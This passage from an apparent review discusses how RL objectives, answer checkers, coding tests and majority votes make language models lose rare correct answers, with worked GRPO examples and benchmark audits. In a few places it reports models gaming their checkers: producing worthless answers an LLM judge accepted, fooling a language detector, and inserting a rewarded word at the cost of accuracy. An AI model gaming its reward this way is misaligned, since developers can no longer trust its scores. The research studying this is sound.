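A target counts as single-peaked here unless *all* high-reward answers are highly probable. A rare correct answer can therefore become more likely with training even when the target is single-peaked. Suppose a model gives a common correct solution 30% of the time, an unusual correct one 1% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. If the verifier accepts both correct solutions and β is small, the wrong answers almost disappear and the correct ones keep their 30 to 1 ratio, so the unusual solution rises from 1% to about 3%. If the verifier falsely rejects the unusual solution, it disappears along with the wrong answers, so under this objective false rejection harms it far more than rarity does.

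*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. The proof is sound, but that probability can be so small that no user would ever see the answer. In the worked example with β at 0.01, the correct answer would keep a probability of about one in 10^18.

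Some developers omit the KL penalty. The reinforcement learning stage of the open model Olmo 3 has none, according to Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* Without the penalty, nothing safeguards diversity, as *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) notes. If all correct answers earn the same reward, any mixture of them scores equally well, including one that contains only the most common answer, so nothing in the objective preserves even the 30 to 1 ratio.

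Researchers disagree about which part of the objective to blame. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blames the maximizing of average reward, which a KL penalty can counteract but not remove. It proposes dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome, so that rare successes count for more. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blames the direction in which the standard objective measures the distance to its target. When a model can't match the target exactly, that direction favors concentrating on some of the accepted answers over covering them all. GX-Chen and colleagues consider the direction less important, but their analysis assumes a model flexible enough to reach the optimum. Much of the disagreement is about how close real models get to that optimum.

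GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy adds a bonus to the reward of each good but rare answer, just large enough to cancel its low starting probability. In their tests on language models and on models that design molecules, this increased diversity without lowering quality. But the bonus goes only to answers that already score above a threshold, so it would not help a rare answer that the evaluator rejects.

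### Keeping the correct answer at 40%

Xiao and colleagues set out to make a model's answers match the raters' preferences exactly. Their method, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's answers are. The optimum is then

new probability ∝ exp(reward),

and the starting model drops out. In the worked example, the correct and wrong answers end up in the ratio 1 to 1.5, so the model gives the correct one 40% of the time. Xiao and colleagues prove that no other penalty achieves this, apart from versions that differ only in terms with no effect on the result.

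Dropping the starting model matters because real starting models often have preferences far more lopsided than 30 to 70. When Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to the same prompt, the starting model often gave one a vastly higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preference was much weaker. They suspect that length is part of the reason. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer responses tend to be far less probable for reasons unrelated to quality.

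The starting model also keeps the output readable. Pure preference matching gives every string of words a little probability, and vastly more strings are meaningless than sensible. A small model trained this way had a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under the usual KL penalty (lower perplexity generally indicates more natural text). Xiao and colleagues therefore limited the matching to responses to which the starting model gives a reasonably high probability. This reduced the mismatch between the model and the raters' preferences, as estimated by the reward model, by 29% on one model and 41% on another. The method could still fail for a correct answer that the starting model hardly ever gives, because that answer may fall outside the limit.

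On a factual question, a model that gives the correct answer 40% of the time would still be wrong more often than right. Even if 90% of raters preferred the correct answer, a model that matched them would give the wrong one 10% of the time. Xiao and colleagues intend the method for prompts that have no single correct answer.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) splits the KL penalty into one part that keeps answers varied and another that keeps the model near its starting point, so that developers can adjust them separately. The best results came from a setting between standard training and exact proportional representation. Some sharpening helps when raters disagree because of random mistakes, since it removes noise as a majority vote does. In the example of the outvoted experts, the same sharpening would remove the correct answer.

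### Rare behavior lost without a penalty

Supervised fine-tuning can make a correct answer rarer simply because the training data omits it, as in the leap-year example. In methods such as STaR and RAFT, the model writes many answers, an evaluator selects some of them, and developers fine-tune the model on the selected answers.

Suppose the evaluator keeps 60% of the wrong answers in the worked example and 40% of the correct ones. Out of every 100 answers, it keeps 42 wrong and 12 correct, so a model that copies the kept answers faithfully will be correct 22% of the time, the same as with RLHF at β = 1. If the developers repeat the process with the new model, each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by two thirds. After ten rounds, the model is correct 0.7% of the time, the same as after one run of RLHF with stronger optimization, at β = 0.1.

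Rare answers can vanish even if the evaluator never makes a mistake. If a model finds an unusual correct solution once in 1,000 attempts and writes 16 answers to the problem, there is a 98% chance that the solution won't be among them for the evaluator to keep.

The same can happen when the examples come from other models. Developers trained one version of Olmo 3 on worked answers from two other models. By Karouzos and colleagues' measure, this stage removed 62% of the base model's diversity before any training on preferences or rewards. If a correct approach was missing from those examples, developers would not find the loss by checking the evaluator's rejections for mistakes, because no evaluator had judged that approach.

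## Answer keys, unit tests and automatic checkers that reject correct work

An automatic checker can reject correct work because it compares an answer with what its author expected, and a correct answer can differ from that in ways that don't matter. OpenAI found many such rejections when it audited two widely used programming benchmarks.

### Coding tests that reject working code

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks for measuring how well models fix software. Each task comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and must write a change that passes tests it can't see. The programmers who made the original repair wrote those tests to check their own solution, so the tests can reject a different solution that works just as well.

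OpenAI had engineers screen the tasks in SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests before releasing it in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that the task didn't specify. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had other faults.

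One task is to change Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, so that its diagrams include type information. The tests start by importing a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a solution that uses any other name fails before the tests run any of its code. In a task from the math library SymPy, the original fix dealt with three problems, but the description covers only one. Models often fixed that problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

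The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, which are more likely to have unfair tests. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set, and the audit didn't cover 362 of the tasks in that set.

Some models passed unfair tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it already knew which software version had introduced the parameter. A test like this can fail a model that works out its own solution and pass one that has seen the answer.

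METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, found much less false rejection in the same benchmark. In a March 2026 study, it asked maintainers of three of the projects to review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. The tests had rejected a valid change on only one task. With so few tasks, the true rate could be almost 20%. The samples also differ, since OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, while many of METR's failed changes came from weaker models and were presumably wrong.

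OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The figure was 27.4% in an automated review and 34.1% in a review by human engineers.

Some of these faults let bad work through. An incomplete repair can pass when a test checks too little, and the engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks. METR found a larger gap in SWE-bench Verified, concluding that about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests would not be merged into the real projects. That figure adjusts for the strictness of METR's reviewers, who accepted only 68% of the human repairs that the projects had merged. The reviewers rejected many changes over code quality, so not every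 rejection means that the tests passed something broken. Still, the same set of tests can be both too strict and too lenient, for example by requiring a particular function name while missing damage elsewhere in the program.

### How a rejection becomes a penalty

A benchmark only measures a finished model. RLVR uses the same kinds of check during training, so a wrong verdict changes the model. The most common algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several answers to the same problem, the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and GRPO turns each reward into an advantage:

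advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight answers, six of them correct. The checker accepts five of the correct answers and rejects the sixth along with the two wrong ones. The average reward is 5/8, or 0.625, and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each rejected answer, including the correct one, gets an advantage of (0 − 0.625)/0.484, or about −1.29.

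| Answer | How many | Advantage it gets | Advantage with perfect checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | 5 | +0.77 | +0.58 |
| Correct, rejected | 1 | −1.29 | +0.58 |
| Wrong, rejected | 2 | −1.29 | −1.73 |

Training penalizes the rejected correct answer exactly as much as each wrong one. It also penalizes the wrong answers less than it should, because the checker has counted a correct answer among them.

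The size of the penalty depends on the other answers. If the checker had accepted all seven of the others, the one rejected answer would have an advantage of −2.65. A correct answer in an unusual form therefore gets the heaviest penalty on problems that the model otherwise gets right. (Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, which makes this effect much weaker.)

If the checker rejects all eight answers, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This matters most on hard problems, where a model may find the right answer only once in eight attempts. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports results from training two models on difficult math problems. Early in training, the rule-based checker rejected every answer to about half of the problems. When the researchers had language models regrade the same answers, that share fell to about 35%.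 So on roughly 15% of the problems, the model had produced a correct answer but learned nothing from it.

### How often checkers reject correct answers

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of checker errors in RLVR. They found that rule-based math checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while language-model judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones, with exceptions in both groups.

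Xu and colleagues found that 38.5% of 226,000 math answers rejected by Prime Verifier, a common rule-based checker, were correct. They had a model answer each problem in a large collection four times and ran the answers through the checker. Two language models then regraded the rejected answers, and the researchers counted an answer as correct only if both models judged it correct. The researchers read 200 of these themselves and disagreed with one.

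The 38.5% figure is a share of the responses the checker rejected, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all the model's responses. The collection has more than 250,000 problems, so the model wrote over a million answers. If the checker accepted most of the rest, it wrongly rejected roughly one correct answer in ten, which is still a lot but far less than 38.5%.

Other measurements fit the lower estimate. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest of the four datasets. On general science questions, one checker accepted 47% of the correct answers. A rule-based checker may fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes", or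 0.5π with 90°. The checkers also missed more correct answers when stronger models wrote them. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex problems that only the stronger models can solve, because the answers to those problems are harder to match.

The survey also reports results from *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026), in which four math checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of correct answers. Xin took answers from answer keys and rewrote them in ways that can't change their meaning, so any rejection had to be a mistake. One program accepted 53.8% under one setting and 79.9% under another. Most of its failures under both settings involved spaces, line breaks and punctuation. For example, an answer could pass on its own but fail with a period after it.

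These percentages shouldn't be read as error rates in training, because half of Xin's rewrites changed only spacing or punctuation, and models don't produce such variants at the same rate. Xin also scored each checker only on the kinds of answer it is designed to handle, so the four were not tested on quite the same set. One checker never rejected an answer unless that answer made it crash or time out. But it accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more, because it tolerated errors of one part in 10,000.

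Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Zhu and Kang collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong and found that 16.4% of them were correct. Some had been rejected because the answer key was incomplete, and others because the checker missed an equivalent form.

Whether unit tests for code are too lenient or too strict depends on who wrote them. The original tests in HumanEval, an early set of programming problems, were too lenient. When Liu and colleagues expanded them 80-fold, models' success rates fell by as much as 28.9%, according to a survey by Gupta and Joshi. Tests written by language models tend to be too strict. In an audit by Rajan that the survey also covers, 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote to repair weak test suites were defective and rejected the known correct solution.

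In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write checkers for 222 tasks, then ran the checkers on solutions known to be valid or invalid. Depending on the model, the checkers accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of the valid solutions, but rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the invalid ones. In one task, an agent at a bank had to submit a customer's credit card application and record why an account was closing. GPT-6-astra's checker permitted only certain tools and left out a harmless lookup of the customer's past disputes. All nine valid solutions used that lookup, so the checker rejected them.

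In the records that Yin and colleagues analyzed in detail, about nine in ten false rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to a task. Under GRPO, such a task would provide no training signal, because every answer would earn the same reward. A checker that accepts some correct solutions and rejects others affects the model's behavior more.

### Combining the two error rates

Researchers often combine the two kinds of error into one number, called Youden's index or J:

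J = 1 − (share of correct answers rejected) − (share of wrong answers accepted).

A perfect checker has a J of 1. If J is 0, the checker accepts wrong answers as often as correct ones, so its verdicts carry no information. If J is negative, it accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones.

Gupta and Joshi give both error rates for several math checkers. The two results below for MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, come from Cai and colleagues, and the reward model result comes from El Mansouri and colleagues. The last row is from VerifierBench, and a crash counts as an error there.

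| Checker | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language-model judge on MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B reward model | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |
| Checkers written by GPT-6-astra | 32.6% | 5.4% | 0.62 |

The rows use different test sets, so small differences in J mean little.

J can be high for a whole dataset but negative for one problem in it. The mislabeled triangle problem in Claude Opus 4.6's training is an example, because training on its label rewarded one particular wrong answer over the correct one.

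### What false rejections do to training

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out how J affects GRPO when a checker's errors are random. A correct answer receives an average reward of 1 minus the false rejection rate, while a wrong answer's average reward equals the false acceptance rate. J is the difference between these two averages. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so the average advantage is J/σ higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one. Training therefore favors correct answers whenever J is above zero, even if the checker is quite bad.

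In one test, researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped some of the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems.

| J | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
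| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

A checker that rejected 70% of correct answers still improved the model, but by 3.2 points instead of 8.0. The theory predicts that the noisy runs would eventually catch up, but the experiment can't confirm this because it stopped after two passes through the data.

False acceptances did more harm than false rejections at the same J, and Rad and colleagues call them especially dangerous. Their formula suggests that this depends on how often the model is already right. When the model is right 12.8% of the time, the two checkers with a J of 0.3 have a J/σ of about 1.56 if they only reject too much and 0.68 if they only accept too much. When it is right 90% of the time, the figures are 0.68 and 1.76, so false rejections slow learning more. This calculation assumes large groups of answers and random errors, but it fits the example of the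 lone rejected answer, whose penalty was heaviest when the rest of the group did well.

Other experiments also found that models can tolerate many random errors. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. A Qwen model still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed 30%. El Mansouri and colleagues, using a different training setup, found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

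The reassuring results rely heavily on Qwen models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from that family. In one of them, a Qwen model specialized in math gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with completely random rewards, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. Researchers disagree about why, and one explanation is that the model had seen the test problems before. A model that improves under random rewards is a poor guide to how much bad verdicts harm other models.

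Real checkers also make systematic mistakes, rejecting the same kinds of correct answer repeatedly, and a model can learn which kinds. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to add and subtract decimals and built consistent mistakes into the checker. In one experiment, it rejected every correct answer that contained a common formatting mark. The models stopped using the mark and then learned almost as well as with a perfect checker, though it took them longer.

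Egashira and colleagues also tried a checker that rejected every answer written in English. At first it rejected nearly everything. Then the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy started to climb. The other model, OLMo, kept answering in English but found a way to make the language detector misidentify it. The researchers point out that a model can't work around a checker that rejects every answer in a whole subject, because it gets no useful signal there and can't improve.

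Consistent false acceptances were far worse, because they reward the model for producing whatever the checker wrongly accepts, whereas consistent false rejections teach it to avoid what the checker wrongly rejects. When the checker accepted any answer that contained a certain word, one model got 0.6% of its answers right, compared with 85.6% under a perfect checker. It had learned to produce the word in a way that ruined its arithmetic. With a different word, accuracy still improved, but less than with a perfect checker.

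So developers who care mainly about accuracy have good reason to prefer a checker that is too strict. But the model in the Chinese experiment adapted by giving up a correct behavior. Changing language or dropping a formatting mark does little harm in an arithmetic test, but a model can also abandon an unusual method or a different way of organizing a program if a checker consistently rejects it.

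J and the accuracy score may not reveal this. Suppose one correct answer in ten takes an unusual form that the checker always rejects, and the checker makes no other mistakes. Its J is 0.9, an excellent score, and the model becomes more accurate during training, even though the unusual form becomes rarer along with the wrong answers. A developer would have to track that form separately to notice the decline.

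An incorrect answer key combines both kinds of error, since it rejects the right answer and accepts a wrong one. The harm depends on whether the model ever gives the wrong answer in the key. If it never does, no answer earns a reward and the problem is wasted. If it sometimes does, training reinforces the mistake. Zhu and Kang replaced correct keys with the model's own wrong answers in their experiments. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy across five math tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

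### What better checkers gain

The usual remedy is to check rejected answers again. TinyV, described in Xu and colleagues' paper of the same name, is a small language model trained to recognize correct answers that Prime Verifier rejects. It checks only the answers Prime Verifier has rejected and adds about 6% overhead to training.

Models trained with TinyV scored 2.6 to 2.8 points higher on average across four math tests. Most of that gain came from one test, which the researchers built from problems whose answers are hard to check.

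| Model | Test with hard-to-check answers | Average of the three other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.6% → 68.7% | 49.5% → 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 62.7% → 69.1% | 55.3% → 56.9% |

*Accuracy after training with Prime Verifier alone → with TinyV added.*

The researchers also trained on problems where they knew false rejections occurred, so the benefit on an ordinary collection of problems would probably be smaller. On the other hand, they graded the three other tests with Prime Verifier, so those scores would miss any increase in correct answers written in forms it can't recognize.

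Huang and colleagues built a similar hybrid, in which a language model reviews answers the rules reject. They trained a model on a standard dataset, and its average score on six common math tests rose from 41.0% to 55.0% with rules alone and to 57.3% with the hybrid. The rules therefore produced most of the improvement, even though they rejected many correct answers. Training took 25.7% longer with the hybrid, but training longer with rules alone did not close the gap. In general science, where the rules rejected more than half of the correct answers, the hybrid scored 3.6 points higher than rules alone.

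Developers can also leave the checker alone and correct for its errors. Cai and colleagues' method sends about a tenth of the rejected answers to a small model, estimates the false rejection rate from the results, and adjusts the training to match. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the researchers deliberately made the checker reject certain formats. With real checkers, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points. The correction assumes that the checker is equally likely to reject any correct answer, which is not true of a checker that always rejects one unusual form.

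A second judge that reviews only rejections can recover correct answers, but it can't catch wrong answers that the rules accepted, and it adds a false acceptance whenever it overturns a correct rejection. Xu and colleagues don't report how often TinyV does this. In Huang and colleagues' tests of finished answers, more than 98% of the answers that the hybrid accepted were correct.

Training can make a judge less reliable than such tests suggest. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model in their hybrid to recognize more correct answers, and it did better on a fixed set of examples. But after about 450 rounds of training, the model being trained with this judge began producing worthless answers that the judge accepted. Its rewards rose sharply while its actual accuracy fell, and even its best version scored only 55.6%, barely more than with the rules alone. Another judge, which gives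 a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, showed no sign of this problem in the same kind of training.

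## Majority votes that overrule a correct minority

Answer keys and unit tests exist only for problems that someone has already worked out. For other problems, developers can have a model answer the same question many times and treat its most common answer as correct. This often works well, but if the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one, the right answer counts as an error.

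### Why voting usually helps

**Self-consistency** samples several answers to one question from the same model and returns the most common one. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, tested this with a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem contest for strong high school students. A single answer was right 50.9% of the time, and the most common of eight was right 67.9% of the time. At least one of the eight was right 76.5% of the time, so in roughly 9% of cases a correct answer was among the eight but the vote selected a wrong one.

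The Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785, explains why voting helps. If each voter is right more often than chance and the voters make their mistakes independently, a larger jury is more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. For example, suppose each voter chooses between two answers and is right 60% of the time. With nine voters, the majority is right 73% of the time, and with 101 voters, about 98%.

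If each voter is right only 40% of the time, as in the example of the outvoted experts, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. (With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, as long as no wrong answer gets more.)

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways a majority vote can go wrong when all the votes come from one model. The first is that the model's most probable answer is right but loses by chance in a small sample, which collecting more votes fixes. The second is that the most probable answer is wrong, in which case more votes only make the wrong result more certain.

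### Nine judges, two votes

Different companies' models learn from much of the same text, by similar methods, so polling them doesn't provide independent votes. If that text often gets the year 1900 wrong, many of the models will make the same mistake.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled every pair, and Kohli counted their commonest label as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

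effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, but they closed at most 11% of the gap.

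Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people disagreed on. But the panel was also worth only 2.0 votes on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two responses.

Results on multiple-choice questions are similar. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, formed all 4,060 possible trios from 30 models. In every trio, some member correctly answered questions that the best member missed. Yet the trio's vote beat its best member only 9.98% of the time. The figure rises to 18.7% if the best member is picked using a separate set of questions, as it would be in practice.

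### Training on the majority's answer

Self-consistency leaves the model unchanged, but test-time reinforcement learning, introduced in *TTRL* (2025), trains the model on the result of the vote. The model answers each question many times, typically 64, and the most common answer becomes the label. Every response that matches the label earns a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0, even if they are correct. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the label records only the winning answer, so a narrow win counts as much as a unanimous one.

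Gupta and Joshi report that at the start of training in the *TTRL* experiments, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were, because wrong answers tend to be scattered. Suppose a model answers a hard question 64 times, giving one wrong answer five times, the right answer three times, and various other wrong answers 56 times. If the answer given five times becomes the majority label, those five answers are wrongly rewarded and the three right ones are wrongly denied a reward, but the other 56 are correctly denied one.

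| Response | How many | Reward | Advantage under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest wrong answer | 5 | 1 | +3.43 |
| Right answer | 3 | 0 | −0.29 |
| Other wrong answers | 56 | 0 | −0.29 |

The label is wrong, but 56 of the 64 rewards match those a perfect checker would give. The other eight are harmful because they cause training to strongly reinforce one wrong answer and penalize every correct response.

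How often the majority is wrong depends heavily on the model and the test. Gupta and Joshi cite rates of 25.85% on MATH-500 and 73.33% on AIME 2024, from experiments on small models (1 to 4 billion parameters) in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026). In Zhao and colleagues' tests on AIME 2024, the majority of eight answers was wrong 82% of the time when Qwen3-1.7B answered without extended reasoning, 32% when it reasoned at length, and 18% for the larger Qwen3-8B. A wrong majority doesn't always overrule a correct minority. In most of the 32% of cases, none of the eight answers was right.

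Training on the majority answer can produce large gains on small sets of questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 after training on those same questions without their answers. The gains can also carry over to other tests. When Liao and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the AIME questions, its MATH-500 score rose from 32.7% to 65.5%. But random rewards also raised MATH-500 scores substantially in this model family, so the majority votes may not account for all of the improvement.

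Longer runs on larger datasets go worse. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studied several rewards that a model can compute from its own outputs. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, all of them eventually led to collapse, by roughly 1,000 training steps even in the most stable settings. A developer without an answer key would miss the decline, because the reward can keep rising throughout. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the model's reward kept rising. In another group's experiment, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the reward rose.

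### Losses behind a steady average

A model may get worse at some problems even when its average accuracy doesn't fall. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems through training. Across three models, accuracy fell on 21.6% of problems, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. These figures are pooled, and the models differed greatly, as the results on MATH-500 show.

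| Model | Problems degraded | Problems newly learned | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.8% | 0.2% | 43.9% → 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8% | 0.6% | 77.2% → 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 52.9% → 89.1% |

Most of the damage was in the weakest model. Lin and colleagues argue that the average held up because training made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve.

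The Llama figures are hard to reconcile with that explanation. Llama's degraded problems lost 63 percentage points of accuracy on average, and the only group that gained was the 0.2% of problems that were newly learned. These figures imply that average accuracy fell by about 34 points, but it rose by 8. The discrepancy may arise partly because the per-problem figures come from answers sampled during training, while the averages come from separate tests. The 21.6% is therefore better treated as a sign that losses occur than as a reliable rate.

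In the same study, among the MATH-500 problems that Llama ended up getting wrong or doing worse on, the right answer won about 58% of the votes at first but almost none by the final third of training. A plausible reason is that a wrong answer sometimes wins a close vote by luck, and training then makes that answer more common and so more likely to win the next vote.

Lin and colleagues' remedy, TTRL-Guard, tracks how often the winning answer changes. While the winner is still changing, any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes earns a small reward. The method also gives less weight to unstable votes and skips some updates once a contested answer has stopped changing. Average accuracy on four math tests was 2.1 to 5.1 points higher than with plain majority training. But the method can't distinguish a correct minority answer from a wrong one, and it can do little when the correct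 answer is very rare from the start.

### The surprisingly popular answer

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proves that no way of combining votes beats the majority if all voters are equally accurate and make mistakes independently. Identifying a correct minority therefore requires information besides the vote count.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed asking people to answer a question and predict how others will answer it, then choosing the answer that is more popular than predicted. Take the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The right answer is no, since the capital is Harrisburg, but only 35% of people say no. On average, people predict that 25% will say no. Because "no" is more popular than predicted, the rule picks "no".

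The rule works here because people who know the right answer often know about the common mistake too. If the 35% who say no expect 45% of people to agree with them, while the 65% who say yes expect only 14% to say no, the average prediction for no is 0.35 × 45% + 0.65 × 14%, or about 25%, which is below the actual 35%. The rule can fail when a small group holds a false belief that nobody else has heard of, because that belief will also be more popular than expected.

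Ai and colleagues built a version for language models that calculates the expected votes from how often the models agree across a set of questions, instead of asking the models for predictions. In a simulation with two possible answers and four voters of differing accuracy, this version was right 79.9% of the time, compared with 85.1% for majority voting.

They then reversed the rule, calculating the votes to expect if each model had given a different answer. This version was right 90.5% of the time. With two possible answers, the rules differ only in how much each model's vote counts. The original rule gives more weight to models that often disagree with the others, while the reversed rule gives more weight to models that often agree. In the simulation, the voter that disagreed most was the least accurate.

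The model version also lacks the question-specific predictions that made the human version work. Someone who knows about Harrisburg can predict that this particular question will fool people, but an agreement rate averaged over thousands of questions doesn't show which ones will.

The reversed rule gained less on real questions. With four strong models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, it scored 90.0%, compared with 89.3% for majority voting and 91.0% for the best model alone. On questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, it scored 18.7% and majority voting scored 17.2%. Weighting each model's vote by its accuracy, as estimated from the pattern of agreement, raised the score on these questions to 24.8%, but most answers were still wrong.

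### Reading the solutions before deciding

A majority vote counts only final answers, although the reasoning behind them may show which is right. Zhao and colleagues used RLVR to train Qwen3-1.7B to read eight solutions to a problem and write a final one. The resulting model, AggLM, may combine parts of several solutions or correct them all.

The training data came from about 40,000 math problems, with 16 sets of eight solutions for each. It included every set in which the majority was wrong, and half as many sets in which the majority was right. HMMT, in the table below, is a harder student contest.

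| Test | Majority of eight | AggLM | At least one of eight right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 67.9% | 70.7% | 76.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 45.9% | 50.0% | 61.4% |
| HMMT 2024 | 29.0% | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| HMMT 2025 | 26.7% | 32.1% | 44.3% |

AggLM gained most where the eight answers were widely spread, and roughly matched the vote where most of them agreed.

These scores combine AggLM's gains from choosing correct minority answers with any losses from overturning correct majorities. Other versions overturned too many. Without the extra training, the same model scored 63.6% on AIME 2024, below the simple vote. When the researchers trained it only on sets with a wrong majority, it scored 64.2%. It had presumably learned to reject majority answers in general, including correct ones.

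In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) count the two kinds of reversal separately. They had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answer 1,754 questions independently and then debate them for two rounds. After the debate, the models were split two to one on 686 questions. The model in the minority was right on 175 of these, or 25.5%.

Minority Sentinel is a small statistical classifier that estimates the probability that the dissenter in a debate is right, and overturns the majority only when that probability is high enough. It uses 22 features of the debate, such as how many endorsements each side's reasoning received and whether the dissenter held firm and brought new arguments. Eight of these come from GPT-4o's assessment of the reasoning.

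| Who decides the split questions | Right dissenters recovered | Right majorities overturned | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the dissenter | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| GPT-4o, reading the debate | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

GPT-4o recovered more of the correct dissenters but did more harm than good overall. The researchers suspect that it tends to miss the same things the debaters miss. Minority Sentinel did better by intervening rarely, but it left 136 of the 175 correct dissenters overruled.

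In three of the nine wrong reversals, the question was ambiguous and the dissenter's answer was reasonable but didn't match the answer key. In the other six, the dissenter was wrong but argued as a correct dissenter would, holding firm and giving reasons that looked independent. Seven of the nine came from science and math questions. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the probability threshold for each dataset using the same predictions they reported. With a single threshold for all six datasets, the gain was at most 1.1 points.

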